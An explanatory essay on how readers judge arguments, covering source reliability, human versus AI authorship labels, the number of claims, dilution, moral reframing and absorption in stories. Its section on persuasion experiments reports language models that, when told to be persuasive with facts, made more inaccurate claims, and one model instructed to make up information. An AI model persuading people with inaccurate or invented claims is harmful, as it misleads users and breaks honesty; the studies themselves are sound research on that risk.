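Suppose a reader is 50 per cent sure that an eye test causes rabbits severe pain, and a vet then tells her that it does. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the vet is reliable and reports the truth, and a 20 per cent chance that the vet is equally likely to say the test is painful or that it isn't. If the test is painful, the chance of hearing this report is 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. If it isn't, the chance is 0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The report is nine times as likely if the test is painful, so she should now be 90 per cent sure that it is.

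If the same claim arrives in an anonymous email that she gives only a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, the two figures are 0.6 and 0.4, and she should be 60 per cent sure. On these assumptions the email can't make her more confident than that, even if it describes fifty flawless studies, because an unreliable sender could have made them up. If she thinks the sender usually lies, the email should make her less sure than before.

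Hahn and her co-authors tested whether people reason roughly in this way. They gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues in which one person tried to convince another, for example that a drug was safe because no study had found side effects. The speaker had read about one experiment or fifty, either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address called "excitingnews". The students rated how convinced the listener should be. Both the number of experiments and the source affected the ratings, and going from one experiment to fifty raised them more when the source was *Science*, as the formula predicts.

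In a second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated how strongly they themselves believed that an energy drink would give them energy, before and after reading an argument that it would. The argument came from either a consumer watchdog or the circular email. There were three versions: the strongest relied on test results, the middle one on quotes from athletes, and the weakest on the claim that the bubbles tingled. The source had a clear effect only for the middle argument, which changed beliefs more when it came from the watchdog.

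That result is harder to defend than the first. The email was the only source for the test results in the strongest argument, so students should have discounted them. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed some discounting, but the students may also have taken precise figures at face value.

### Premises and inferences

The formula applies to claims that a reader can't check for herself. For example, she has better reason to believe that testing mascara on rabbits' eyes causes serious suffering if a vet says so than if a plumber does, because she can't examine the rabbits. But she can check an inference using only what is on the page, so the version of the mascara argument that leaves out the trivial benefit is invalid whoever puts it forward.

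Mercier and Sperber (2019), two cognitive scientists who study why people reason, give the classic example of a mathematical proof, which should convince a competent audience just as much when it comes from a scoundrel. They expect a speaker's status to affect how hard people try to understand his reasons, but not what they conclude from a given amount of effort. In an experiment they report, people read equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to change how they rated the arguments.

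Someone who can't follow a long proof may reasonably take a mathematician's word that it is valid. But an evaluator who does the same is only repeating the mathematician's judgement, and whoever asked for her opinion will count the mathematician's twice.

Knowing who is speaking can also give readers a reason to look for omissions. A cosmetics company that defends its own animal tests may state only true facts and leave out the ones that hurt its case. Moral premises are the hardest to judge by their source, because without agreed answers readers can't estimate how reliable a supposed moral expert is, whether a priest, a philosopher or an AI system.

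### Fallacies with a human label

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested whether people keep the author out of their judgement of an inference. They recruited 505 Americans online and gave them a brief introduction to logical fallacies. Each participant then read 32 comments on news articles and rated how logically accurate each one was, from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained one of eight fallacies:

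- appeal to authority, to the majority, to nature or to tradition
- appeal to worse problems ("why worry about this when others have it worse?")
- false dilemma, which presents two options as the only ones
- hasty generalisation from too few cases
- slippery slope, which claims without support that one step will lead to disaster

Participants saw one of four authorship labels, or no label, on all the comments they read. The comments were the same whatever the label, and people had written all of them with AI assistance. At the end, participants also rated how much they trusted the commenter.

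| Label | Logic rating of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

The comments without a fallacy averaged 3.84, and the label made little difference to their ratings. People who saw no label rated these comments about 1.4 points above the fallacious ones. The gap was only about 0.5 points among people who saw the human label, which said that a person had mainly written the comment. The AI label made no difference compared with no label.

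The human label raised only the ratings of fallacious comments, although the ratings of sound comments also had room to rise. This pattern differs from belief bias, which mostly makes people readier to accept good and bad arguments alike. It looks more like a loss of sensitivity to whether an argument is sound, though the published averages aren't enough to calculate d′.

Less careful reading would explain why participants who saw either of the two human labels missed more. They finished in about 25 minutes on average, three minutes faster than the others, which saved about six seconds per comment. They were about as confident in their ratings as everyone else, so a supervisor could not have told from their confidence that they were missing more.

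Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' ratings hardly changed with the label. Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points higher than fallacious ones, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude. All three gaps were larger than the gap for people who saw a human label and smaller than the gap for people who saw no label. A model largely unaffected by labels may therefore still be a worse judge than a person who sees none, although people and models may use a five-point scale differently.

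The people and the models also missed different fallacies. The people gave relatively high ratings to hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, while the models did so for appeals to nature and tradition. Appeals to nature are common in moral argument ("eating meat is natural, so it is permissible"), so a model would be a poor second reader for catching them.

Several features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about moral arguments. The researchers chose neutral topics, such as digital rights and culture, to keep politics and strong emotion out. People who judge moral arguments usually have an opinion on the conclusion, and nobody knows whether the label would affect them more or less. Participants had also just learned what fallacies were, and half of what they read was fallacious, so they were probably more alert than ordinary readers.

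The standard for a "fallacy" was also imperfect, because expert annotators often disagreed about the comments in the researchers' dataset. And an appeal to authority can be reasonable, on Hahn and colleagues' account, if the authority is reliable on the point in question. The effect of the human label is also much larger than the label effects in other studies and comes from one experiment, so a replication may well find a smaller effect.

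### AI labels on persuasive messages

Many governments want to label AI text, partly in the hope that readers will be more careful with it. The European Union's AI Act requires some such labels. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label changes how far a message moves people. Its 1,601 American participants each read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. GPT-4o had written all the messages.

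On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.7 points on a hundred-point scale. Support rose by 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one (95 per cent interval: 2.9 less to 0.8 more), and almost exactly as much with the AI label as with no label. Of the participants who saw a label, 92 per cent believed it, so they had not ignored the labels.

The study was large enough to detect a difference of 3 points, but not a much smaller one. When the researchers left out participants who did not believe the label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.8 points, which just missed statistical significance. Older participants moved 3.1 points less with the AI label than with the human one. A human label may therefore make a message slightly more persuasive, but an AI label on its own does not seem to protect readers.

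This does not contradict the fallacy experiment. According to an earlier version of the article (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked GPT-4o for messages based on evidence and expert endorsement, then corrected the factual errors by hand. These messages were closer to the sound comments, on which labels made little difference, than to the fallacious ones. Neither study shows whether an AI label would make a flawed message less persuasive. Both labels also mentioned expertise, so a message labelled only "written by AI" might have been less persuasive.

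An AI label tends to lower people's ratings of a message more than it reduces the message's effect on their attitudes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, especially when the human was supposedly an expert. In another experiment, people who learned that advice came from an AI thought the source less competent, but they rated the advice no lower and were just as willing to use it. As O'Keefe's reviews showed, people's judgments of a message's persuasiveness are a poor guide to its effect.

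*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a larger body of evidence that supports the same conclusion, a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators did equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, though AI did worse at changing what people said they intended to do.

In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, people who saw a label on a post with an AI-generated image believed the post's main claim less, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. On the Bayesian account, this is the right response. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only because a camera was there, so a reader who learns that an AI made the picture loses that reason to believe in the flood. Learning that an AI wrote an argument does not remove the argument's reasons in this way, though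 she should still check any facts she was taking on trust.

### Arguing less with an AI and following its answers

People may behave differently in a conversation. For *From People to Prompts* (2026), the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino and his co-author had participants discuss matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant had said at first. They report that participants argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and changed their minds more as a result. In pilot studies, people had described AI as unpersuadable because its opinions were fixed in advance or not real opinions at all, so participants apparently saw little point in objecting.

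Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, and studies of conversations about false beliefs have found different results. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a study in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief fell more when they thought they were talking to a human. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports on a study of 955 people in which GPT-4o weakened belief in conspiracy theories and other false claims whether or not people recognised it as an AI. The difference could arise because people who hold a conspiracy theory have more to say in its defence than people who prefer to exercise in the evening, and will argue with a human or an AI, but nobody has tested this.

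If Tomaino's explanation is right for everyday opinions, it also matters for evaluators. People often discover what is wrong with an argument by trying to answer it. An evaluator who doesn't bother to object because the AI won't listen loses a chance to find flaws, which is her task whether or not the author can change its mind. Asking her to write the best objection for a colleague would give her an audience.

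People also tend to accept an AI's answers when they have asked for help. The technology news site Futurism describes experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania in which people answered reasoning and knowledge questions and could consult ChatGPT. In one experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted it followed its answer 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

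If we treat following an answer as accepting it, these rates give a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about −1.1. People could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they leaned heavily towards accepting both. Someone whose chatbot has nearly always been right has a fair reason to trust it on a question she can't answer herself. Trusting it becomes a problem when she could have checked the answer, for example by looking for an invalid step in a short argument.

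The figures also aren't evidence that people trust AI more than human advisers. To test that, the researchers would have to give another group the same answers labeled as a person's advice, and Futurism mentions no such comparison. The people in this experiment had also chosen to ask for help, whereas those in the fallacy experiment had to judge comments that nobody had recommended to them. An evaluator who asks a chatbot whether an argument is valid is more like the people who asked for help, and she may accept its verdict more readily than she would accept an argument with an AI label.

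### Other people's arguments and one's own

People may be least critical of arguments they believe are their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) showed this by deceiving participants in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. In their second experiment, 174 Americans gave quick answers to five syllogism problems, then wrote an argument for each answer and could change the answer. Finally, they saw each problem again with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their answer once more.

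On one problem, the researchers told each participant that they had given an answer they had not given, and presented the participant's real answer and argument as somebody else's. Afterwards the researchers explained the swap and asked who had noticed. The table covers the 86 people who had not noticed and whose choices on that problem the researchers could classify.

| | Answer was right | Answer was wrong |
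|---|---|---|
| Kept their quick answer while writing an argument for it | 76% | 80% |
| Accepted their own argument when they thought it was someone else's | 57% | 31% |

When people defended their own answers, they kept wrong ones as often as right ones (a d′ of about zero). A few minutes later, when they thought their own argument was another person's, they rejected it 58 per cent of the time, and their d′ was about 0.7. An earlier experiment with 237 people had almost the same result, with 56 per cent rejecting their own argument. Trouche and colleagues call this selective laziness, because people reason carelessly when they produce arguments and more carefully when they evaluate other people's.

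However, the trick made participants think both that the argument was someone else's and that they disagreed with it, since the researchers had credited them with a different answer. Belief bias may therefore account for most of the difference. Trouche and colleagues accept this, and say that people examine any argument, including their own, superficially when they agree with its conclusion.

The analysis leaves out the participants who noticed the swap, about half of the total. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that they tended to be the better reasoners, so some of those who remained may not have been paying attention to the problems or their own answers. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those who had answered correctly noticed the swap, compared with 30 per cent of those who had not. The results may therefore exaggerate how carelessly good reasoners treat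 their own arguments.

An evaluator who asks an AI to argue for her own view and then edits the argument is partly its author and agrees with its conclusion. No experiment described here tested that situation, but on this evidence she is a poor choice to grade the argument. Someone who disagrees with her would be more likely to find any bad step.

For everyone else, an organisation can hide the author's identity while evaluators judge whether the conclusion follows, then reveal it when they turn to factual premises they can't check. In the fallacy experiment, people who saw no label separated sound comments from fallacious ones as well as anyone, but when the researchers asked participants to rank the labels, they ranked having no label last.

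## Length, number of claims and density of information

A long argument can persuade people more than a short one even if the extra material adds no support for the conclusion. Readers who don't examine the reasons may assume the case is strong because there are many of them, while those who want to examine them may run out of time and take the rest on trust.

### Counting reasons and running out of time

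Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people may learn from experience that length implies strength, because strong messages tend to be longer and more detailed. The Rotman School of Management describes a mock trial in which the prosecution and the defence each gave one, four or seven arguments, and each side did better with more arguments. The rule is often sensible, since a real prosecutor with seven pieces of evidence usually has a better case than one with a single piece.

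Counting the reasons in an argument misleads when they are not independent. Suppose a reader is 50 per cent sure that school uniforms reduce bullying. She then hears of a study whose result is twice as likely if uniforms reduce bullying as if they don't, so she should now be 67 per cent sure. After five independent studies like this one, she should be 97 per cent sure. But if an essay describes the same study in five different ways, she should stay at 67 per cent.

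Even a reader who understands this may not have time to check every claim. Suppose an argument contains one false claim, and an evaluator can check six claims but doesn't know which to suspect. She will find the false one half the time if the argument makes 12 claims, but only about 16 per cent of the time if it makes 37.

### Three arguments or nine

In a 1984 study, Petty and Cacioppo had undergraduates read an editorial promoting a campus policy, with three or nine arguments that were either strong or weak. According to the Rotman School's account, nine arguments persuaded students with little stake in the policy more than three did, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Among students with a stake, the effect of adding arguments depended on their quality. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, with the number of arguments serving as a cue for students who weren't thinking hard.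 Those who were thinking hard presumably found more to like in nine strong arguments than in three, and more to object to in nine weak ones.

In Chaiken's 1980 experiment, by contrast, the number of arguments mattered only to students with a stake. If her arguments were reasonably good, the result for those students fits Petty and Cacioppo's. It is harder to explain why the number made no difference to the others. Perhaps six arguments didn't seem like many to them.

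*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) also compared nine arguments with three. Some students had a real stake because they could vote on their final exam questions. Neither the stake nor the number of arguments had a significant overall effect. The arguments were of moderate quality, which may be why their number didn't matter to students with a stake, but the number should still have influenced the other students. The evidence that the number of arguments alone sways inattentive readers therefore comes from a few old experiments with mixed results.

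### When weak points weaken strong ones

Adding arguments can also backfire. An article from the Smith School of Business describes a 1981 study in which Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley gave people information about strangers. People made less extreme judgements when some of the information was irrelevant. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, and the usual explanation is that people average the pieces of information instead of adding them up.

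Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, found the effect in six experiments with 3,059 Americans. People judged a drug's side effects to be less severe overall when an advertisement listed minor ones alongside the serious ones, so the longer list of warnings made the drug seem safer.

*The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) found in four experiments on political and health topics that adding moderately strong arguments to a strong one increased persuasion, while adding weak ones reduced it. Neither adding nor averaging the strengths of the arguments predicts both results. Suppose a strong argument scores 8, a moderate one 6 and a weak one 2. Adding either the moderate or the weak argument to the strong one raises the total, to 14 or 10, but lowers the average, to 7 or 5.

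| What the reader sees | Adding | Averaging | Averaging that includes a starting attitude of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong argument | 8 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Strong and moderate | 14 | 7 | 4.7 |
| Strong and weak | 10 | 5 | 3.3 |

Only the last column rises when the moderate argument is added and falls when the weak one is added. That column includes the reader's starting attitude in the average, so a new argument helps only if it is stronger than her current attitude.

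Adding a weak argument to a strong one may not reliably dilute its persuasive effect, though. In the preprint *When Less is More*, which covers legal reasoning and AI regulation, this dilution seemed to occur in one study but did not replicate in the next.

Readers can also be wrong to let weak points dilute a strong case. If an essay gives three separate arguments for a conclusion and one of them is sound, the conclusion is true however bad the other two are. A weak point may still be evidence that the writer has run out of better ones. But dilution protects readers only against points they recognise as weak, and an impressive false statistic would make the case look stronger.

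### Telling a model to use facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three experiments on what makes AI systems persuasive, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a written conversation with a model that was trying to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

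The researchers randomly assigned one of eight sets of instructions to each conversation. The basic one only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others added a strategy, such as telling stories or pointing out that other people agreed. The most effective, which told the model to present a lot of facts and evidence, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic one. In general, instructions that led models to make more checkable claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The correlation was .76, but its 95 per cent interval ran from .05 to .99, so it could be much weaker.

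The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings had a correlation of .84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were accurate, but the most persuasive models were less accurate when the researchers told them to use facts.

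| Model | Accurate claims with other instructions | Accurate claims when told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

This version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. With 25 claims instead of 10, a participant would read about 16 accurate claims instead of 8, but also about 10 inaccurate ones instead of 2.

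Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, it was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making more claims.

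Selecting replies for persuasiveness had a similar side effect. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent participants that reply. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points, added about one claim per conversation, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although the researchers had not told the second model to prefer inaccurate replies.

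### Experts against a fast AI and a slow one

If AI systems persuade by supplying more information than a person can, slowing them down should remove their advantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in one of its four experiments, which together covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policies in writing with either a person or one of several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers told the models to rely on information and did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

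The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters, and its lead over the other groups was larger.

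The researchers then invited the debaters back, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI, saw how much they had changed each person's view in their earlier conversations, and read what the AI would have said in their place. The researchers also tested an AI restricted to messages about as long as the debaters', sent after about the same delay.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds to reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
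|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The coached debaters and the restricted AI were equally persuasive (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Coaching did not make the debaters significantly more persuasive. The AI's lead therefore depended on writing more, writing faster, or both. The experiment doesn't show which, because the restriction changed both at once.

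The AI led in changing behaviour as well as attitudes. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

### Why more claims might persuade more

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. The AI used fewer emphatic words than people did, so confident wording did not explain its lead.

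Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible explanations for why messages with more claims persuade more, which their data can't distinguish. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular reader, or readers may take the number of claims as a sign that the argument is strong.

A follow-up survey gives some evidence against the idea that the AI only impressed or overwhelmed people. Psychologists expect changes in attitude to fade faster when people make them without much thought. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Most of the AI's effect was gone, but it had not faded proportionally faster than the humans'.

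The number of claims also can't be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and did no better. Either the debaters' claims were more persuasive on average, or the debaters also persuaded people in other ways.

Participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of .05). Lack of time may be one reason, since the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and 37 claims in that time leaves about 23 seconds for each, including the time to read and reply. But even with more time, many participants probably couldn't have spotted a wrong figure about British policy without looking it up.

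Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, doubts that such results will carry over to everyday life. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. That may protect voters, but not evaluators, whose job is to read the text. However, evaluators often read a single fixed text, which may persuade them less than a conversation would. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

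### Accurate claims and valid arguments

In both sets of experiments, the fact-checkers rated claims one at a time. Nobody recorded whether the conclusions followed from them, so the results don't show whether adding claims makes invalid steps harder to spot. An argument can consist entirely of accurate claims and still be invalid, as in this invented one: "Boxing causes brain damage. Many boxers develop memory problems. Some die in the ring. So the state should ban boxing." The argument also needs the premise that the state should ban dangerous activities that adults choose for themselves, which people disagree about, and more statistics about injuries would not supply it.

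Extra claims can reduce the support for a conclusion that depends on all of them, because the doubts about each premise add up. If the claims are separate reasons, the conclusion can still hold if several are false. An evaluator therefore has to work out which claims the conclusion depends on before she decides what to look up. If she starts by checking the statistics in an argument about boxing, she may spend all her time on them and never ask whether adults should be free to take the risk.

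## Moral framing, stories and emotional language

A writer who wants the state to ban boxing can argue that it injures young men, or that it shames a country that pays to watch. These arguments support the same conclusion but appeal to different values, so a reader may accept one and be unmoved by the other. The writer could also tell the story of one boxer, or write "butchery" instead of "injury". Changes like these can give readers a new reason to accept the conclusion, or just make it more appealing.

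### One policy argued from two sets of values

These two arguments for high American military spending paraphrase articles that the researchers Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer used in an experiment:

- The armed forces unite the nation and make sure that it remains the greatest in the world. So the country should keep spending heavily on them.
- The armed forces help poor and disadvantaged people achieve equal standing. So the country should keep spending heavily on them.

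The first argument appeals to loyalty and authority, and the second to fairness. According to moral foundations theory, people's moral concerns fall into five main groups: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Surveys have found that liberals care more than conservatives about harm and fairness, and conservatives care more about the other three. Moral reframing means arguing for a position from values that the audience holds, whether or not the speaker shares them. The second argument reframes a conservative policy for liberal readers.

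People rarely frame arguments around their audience's moral values without prompting. Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives, and offered successful writers a chance to win $50. Only 9 per cent appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, while 74 per cent appealed to harm or fairness. A third contradicted conservative values. When conservatives wrote to liberals in favour of making English the official language, only 8 per cent appealed to harm or fairness.

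A language model can reframe an argument on request. *ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) describes a system that lists an audience's values and likely objections before it plans what to write, though language models, not people, judged how persuasive the results were.

### How far reframing moved people

In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) first tested the idea on environmental protection. They had 308 Americans each read an article about the harm people do to nature, an article about how contaminated nature has become, or a history of neckties. Conservatives who read about contamination supported environmental protection more than those who read about harm (by 0.60 points on the attitude scale) or neckties (by 0.39). Their attitudes were about the same as those of liberals, whose attitudes did not depend on which text they read. The contamination article also disgusted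 conservatives more than the harm article did, and this explained part of the effect.

But the articles differed in more than the value they appealed to. The contamination article had pictures of smog over a city, a person drinking dirty water and a forest full of rubbish. The harm article had pictures of tree stumps, a barren coral reef and cracked earth. A reader who cares little about purity might still worry more about her drinking water than about a distant reef.

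In 2015 Feinberg and Willer reported four more experiments, each with 258 to 306 participants. The table shows how much more the target readers supported the policy, on a scale from 1 to 5, after the reframed argument.

| Policy | Target readers | Reframed argument | Comparison text | Difference (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama's health care law | Conservatives | Uninsured people mean more disease (purity) | Health coverage is a basic right (fairness) | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
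| High military spending | Liberals | The military helps the disadvantaged (fairness) | The military unites the nation (loyalty and authority) | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Same-sex couples are patriotic Americans (loyalty) | All citizens deserve equal treatment (fairness) | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |
| English as the official language | Liberals | Immigrants would face less discrimination (fairness) | A history of neckties | 0.42 (0.07 to 0.77) |

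These are sizeable effects for one short article, but two of the intervals almost reach zero. The health care article raised conservatives' support for universal health care in general by only 0.26 points, which could be chance. In the marriage experiment, conservatives' support was 0.52 points higher after the loyalty argument than after a neutral article. So the loyalty argument raised their support, and its advantage over the fairness argument did not come only from the fairness argument annoying them.

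The estimates for "conservatives" describe a reader one standard deviation to the right of the average participant, in samples that leaned liberal. On the researchers' seven-point scale, where 4 is the middle, that reader was at about 4.4 in the environmental experiment, 4.7 in the health care one and 4.9 in the marriage one. The results therefore provide little evidence about committed conservatives.

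Liberals also rated the fairness argument for military spending as more persuasive than the loyalty argument, by 0.93 points out of 5. The gap in their support for the policy was smaller. An evaluator who shares the values in an argument may therefore grade it higher even if it changes her mind only a little.

### Replications, failures and side effects

*Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* (Völkel and Feinberg, 2016) extended the method to that year's American presidential election. Conservatives supported Donald Trump less after reading a criticism that appealed to loyalty than after one that appealed to fairness.

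Later results on the environment are less encouraging. Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, mention a successful replication of the contamination experiment in Turkey, but found no effect in their own preregistered study of 705 Americans. They wrote three appeals to protect the environment, based respectively on loyalty, authority and purity. In a pilot study, 64 to 70 per cent of readers identified the intended value from six options. None of the appeals narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives more than an ordinary environmental message did. Kim and colleagues measured people's intentions to save resources and their interest in learning more, whereas Feinberg and Willer had measured attitudes, so both results could be right.

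That explanation does not account for the result of a more direct replication. In *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (2016), Christopher Wolsko and colleagues reported that appeals to patriotism and civic duty brought conservatives closer to liberals on the environment. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) repeated the work in two preregistered studies in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, and the appeals did not close the gap in attitudes or intentions. Climate Access, an organisation for climate campaigners, describes a study by Severson and Coleman in which some moral arguments raised support for climate policy, but no more among conservatives than among liberals.

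One possible reason is that researchers have guessed wrong about what conservatives value most. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,455 people, reported in the preprint *Red, blue, and morally alike* (2026). They found that most conservatives and most liberals had the same top value, care and compassion. Climate messages that matched a person's own top value modestly increased concern and support for climate policy. Messages that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. Joyal-Desmarais, whose doctoral work included a meta-analysis of 604 experiments on matching messages to people, likewise argues that avoiding mismatches is as necessary as achieving matches.

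Reframing can also have side effects. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments with 4,756 Americans on crime surveillance and hiring algorithms. The moral arguments against these technologies persuaded people, but also made them see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong, which may make compromise harder. Arguments that avoided morality also persuaded people, but made them see the issue less in those terms.

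### When reframing supplies a reason

In his lecture notes *The Argument and Some Objections*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill asks why reframing seems to work if there is only weak evidence that liberals and conservatives have different moral psychologies. One answer is that reframing works less often than the first studies implied. Another is that a reframed argument may contain a reason the reader had not considered.

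The fairness argument for military spending is that the armed forces help poor recruits get ahead. If they do, that counts in favour of the spending, and a liberal who had never thought of it should take it into account. Feinberg and Willer found that the argument worked partly because it convinced liberals that the military promotes fairness. A liberal reader can check that claim, and should also ask whether the same money would help poor people more if spent on schools. Anyone who cares about fairness would consider that comparison relevant, so an article that leaves it out is flawed.

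The purity argument for health insurance mixes a good reason with a bad one. Untreated infections spread, which is a reason to treat them. But the article also called uninsured people unclean and disgusting, which would equally support a policy of turning them away from restaurants. Disgust may make a conservative reader favour the law more without giving her any reason to prefer insurance to exclusion.

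The loyalty argument for same-sex marriage, that couples may marry because they are patriotic, seems to imply that unpatriotic couples may not. Few supporters of same-sex marriage believe that, and the law does not test the patriotism of other couples. The argument works better as a reply to someone who thinks gay people are disloyal, because it then corrects a false belief.

An evaluator can look for these problems by writing down the value, the policy and the claim that connects them. If she can't find a connecting claim, or if the claim also supports policies she would reject, the argument may match her values without supporting the policy.

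A speaker does not have to hold a value to argue from it. "You believe in loyalty, and loyalty requires this" can be a good argument from someone who cares little for loyalty, since its validity does not depend on what she values. She misleads her audience only if she pretends to share the value. Some people still seem uncomfortable with arguing this way. Feinberg and Willer showed 171 liberals two arguments for same-sex marriage, one of them based on loyalty, and 64 per cent thought the loyalty argument would persuade conservatives better. Of these, 20 per cent said they would not use it.

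Readers may also object if they learn that an author does not share their values. Feinberg and Willer suggest that conservatives may have assumed that a fellow conservative wrote the contamination article. If so, some of the effect could disappear once readers learned otherwise, but the experiments did not test this. Distrust of any author is a reason to check the facts, but not to doubt a valid inference.

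### Absorption in a story

People may also accept a conclusion because they are absorbed in a story that suggests it. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) called this absorption "transportation" and described it as a combination of attention, mental imagery and feeling. In one of their stories, a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed with beliefs the story suggested, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom.

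Green and Brock also asked readers to mark passages that rang false, and the most absorbed readers marked the fewest. The usual explanation is that objecting to a story takes attention and spoils the experience, so absorbed readers argue back less. A story also gives them less to argue with, because it may never state its conclusion. If a newspaper column said "psychiatric patients are dangerous", they might ask how many of them ever hurt anyone.

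Readers who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping and more believable. Green and Brock partly dealt with this in their last experiment by giving some readers instructions that made absorption harder. Those readers' beliefs and opinions of the characters matched the story less closely. Telling readers that a story was fact or fiction generally made no difference.

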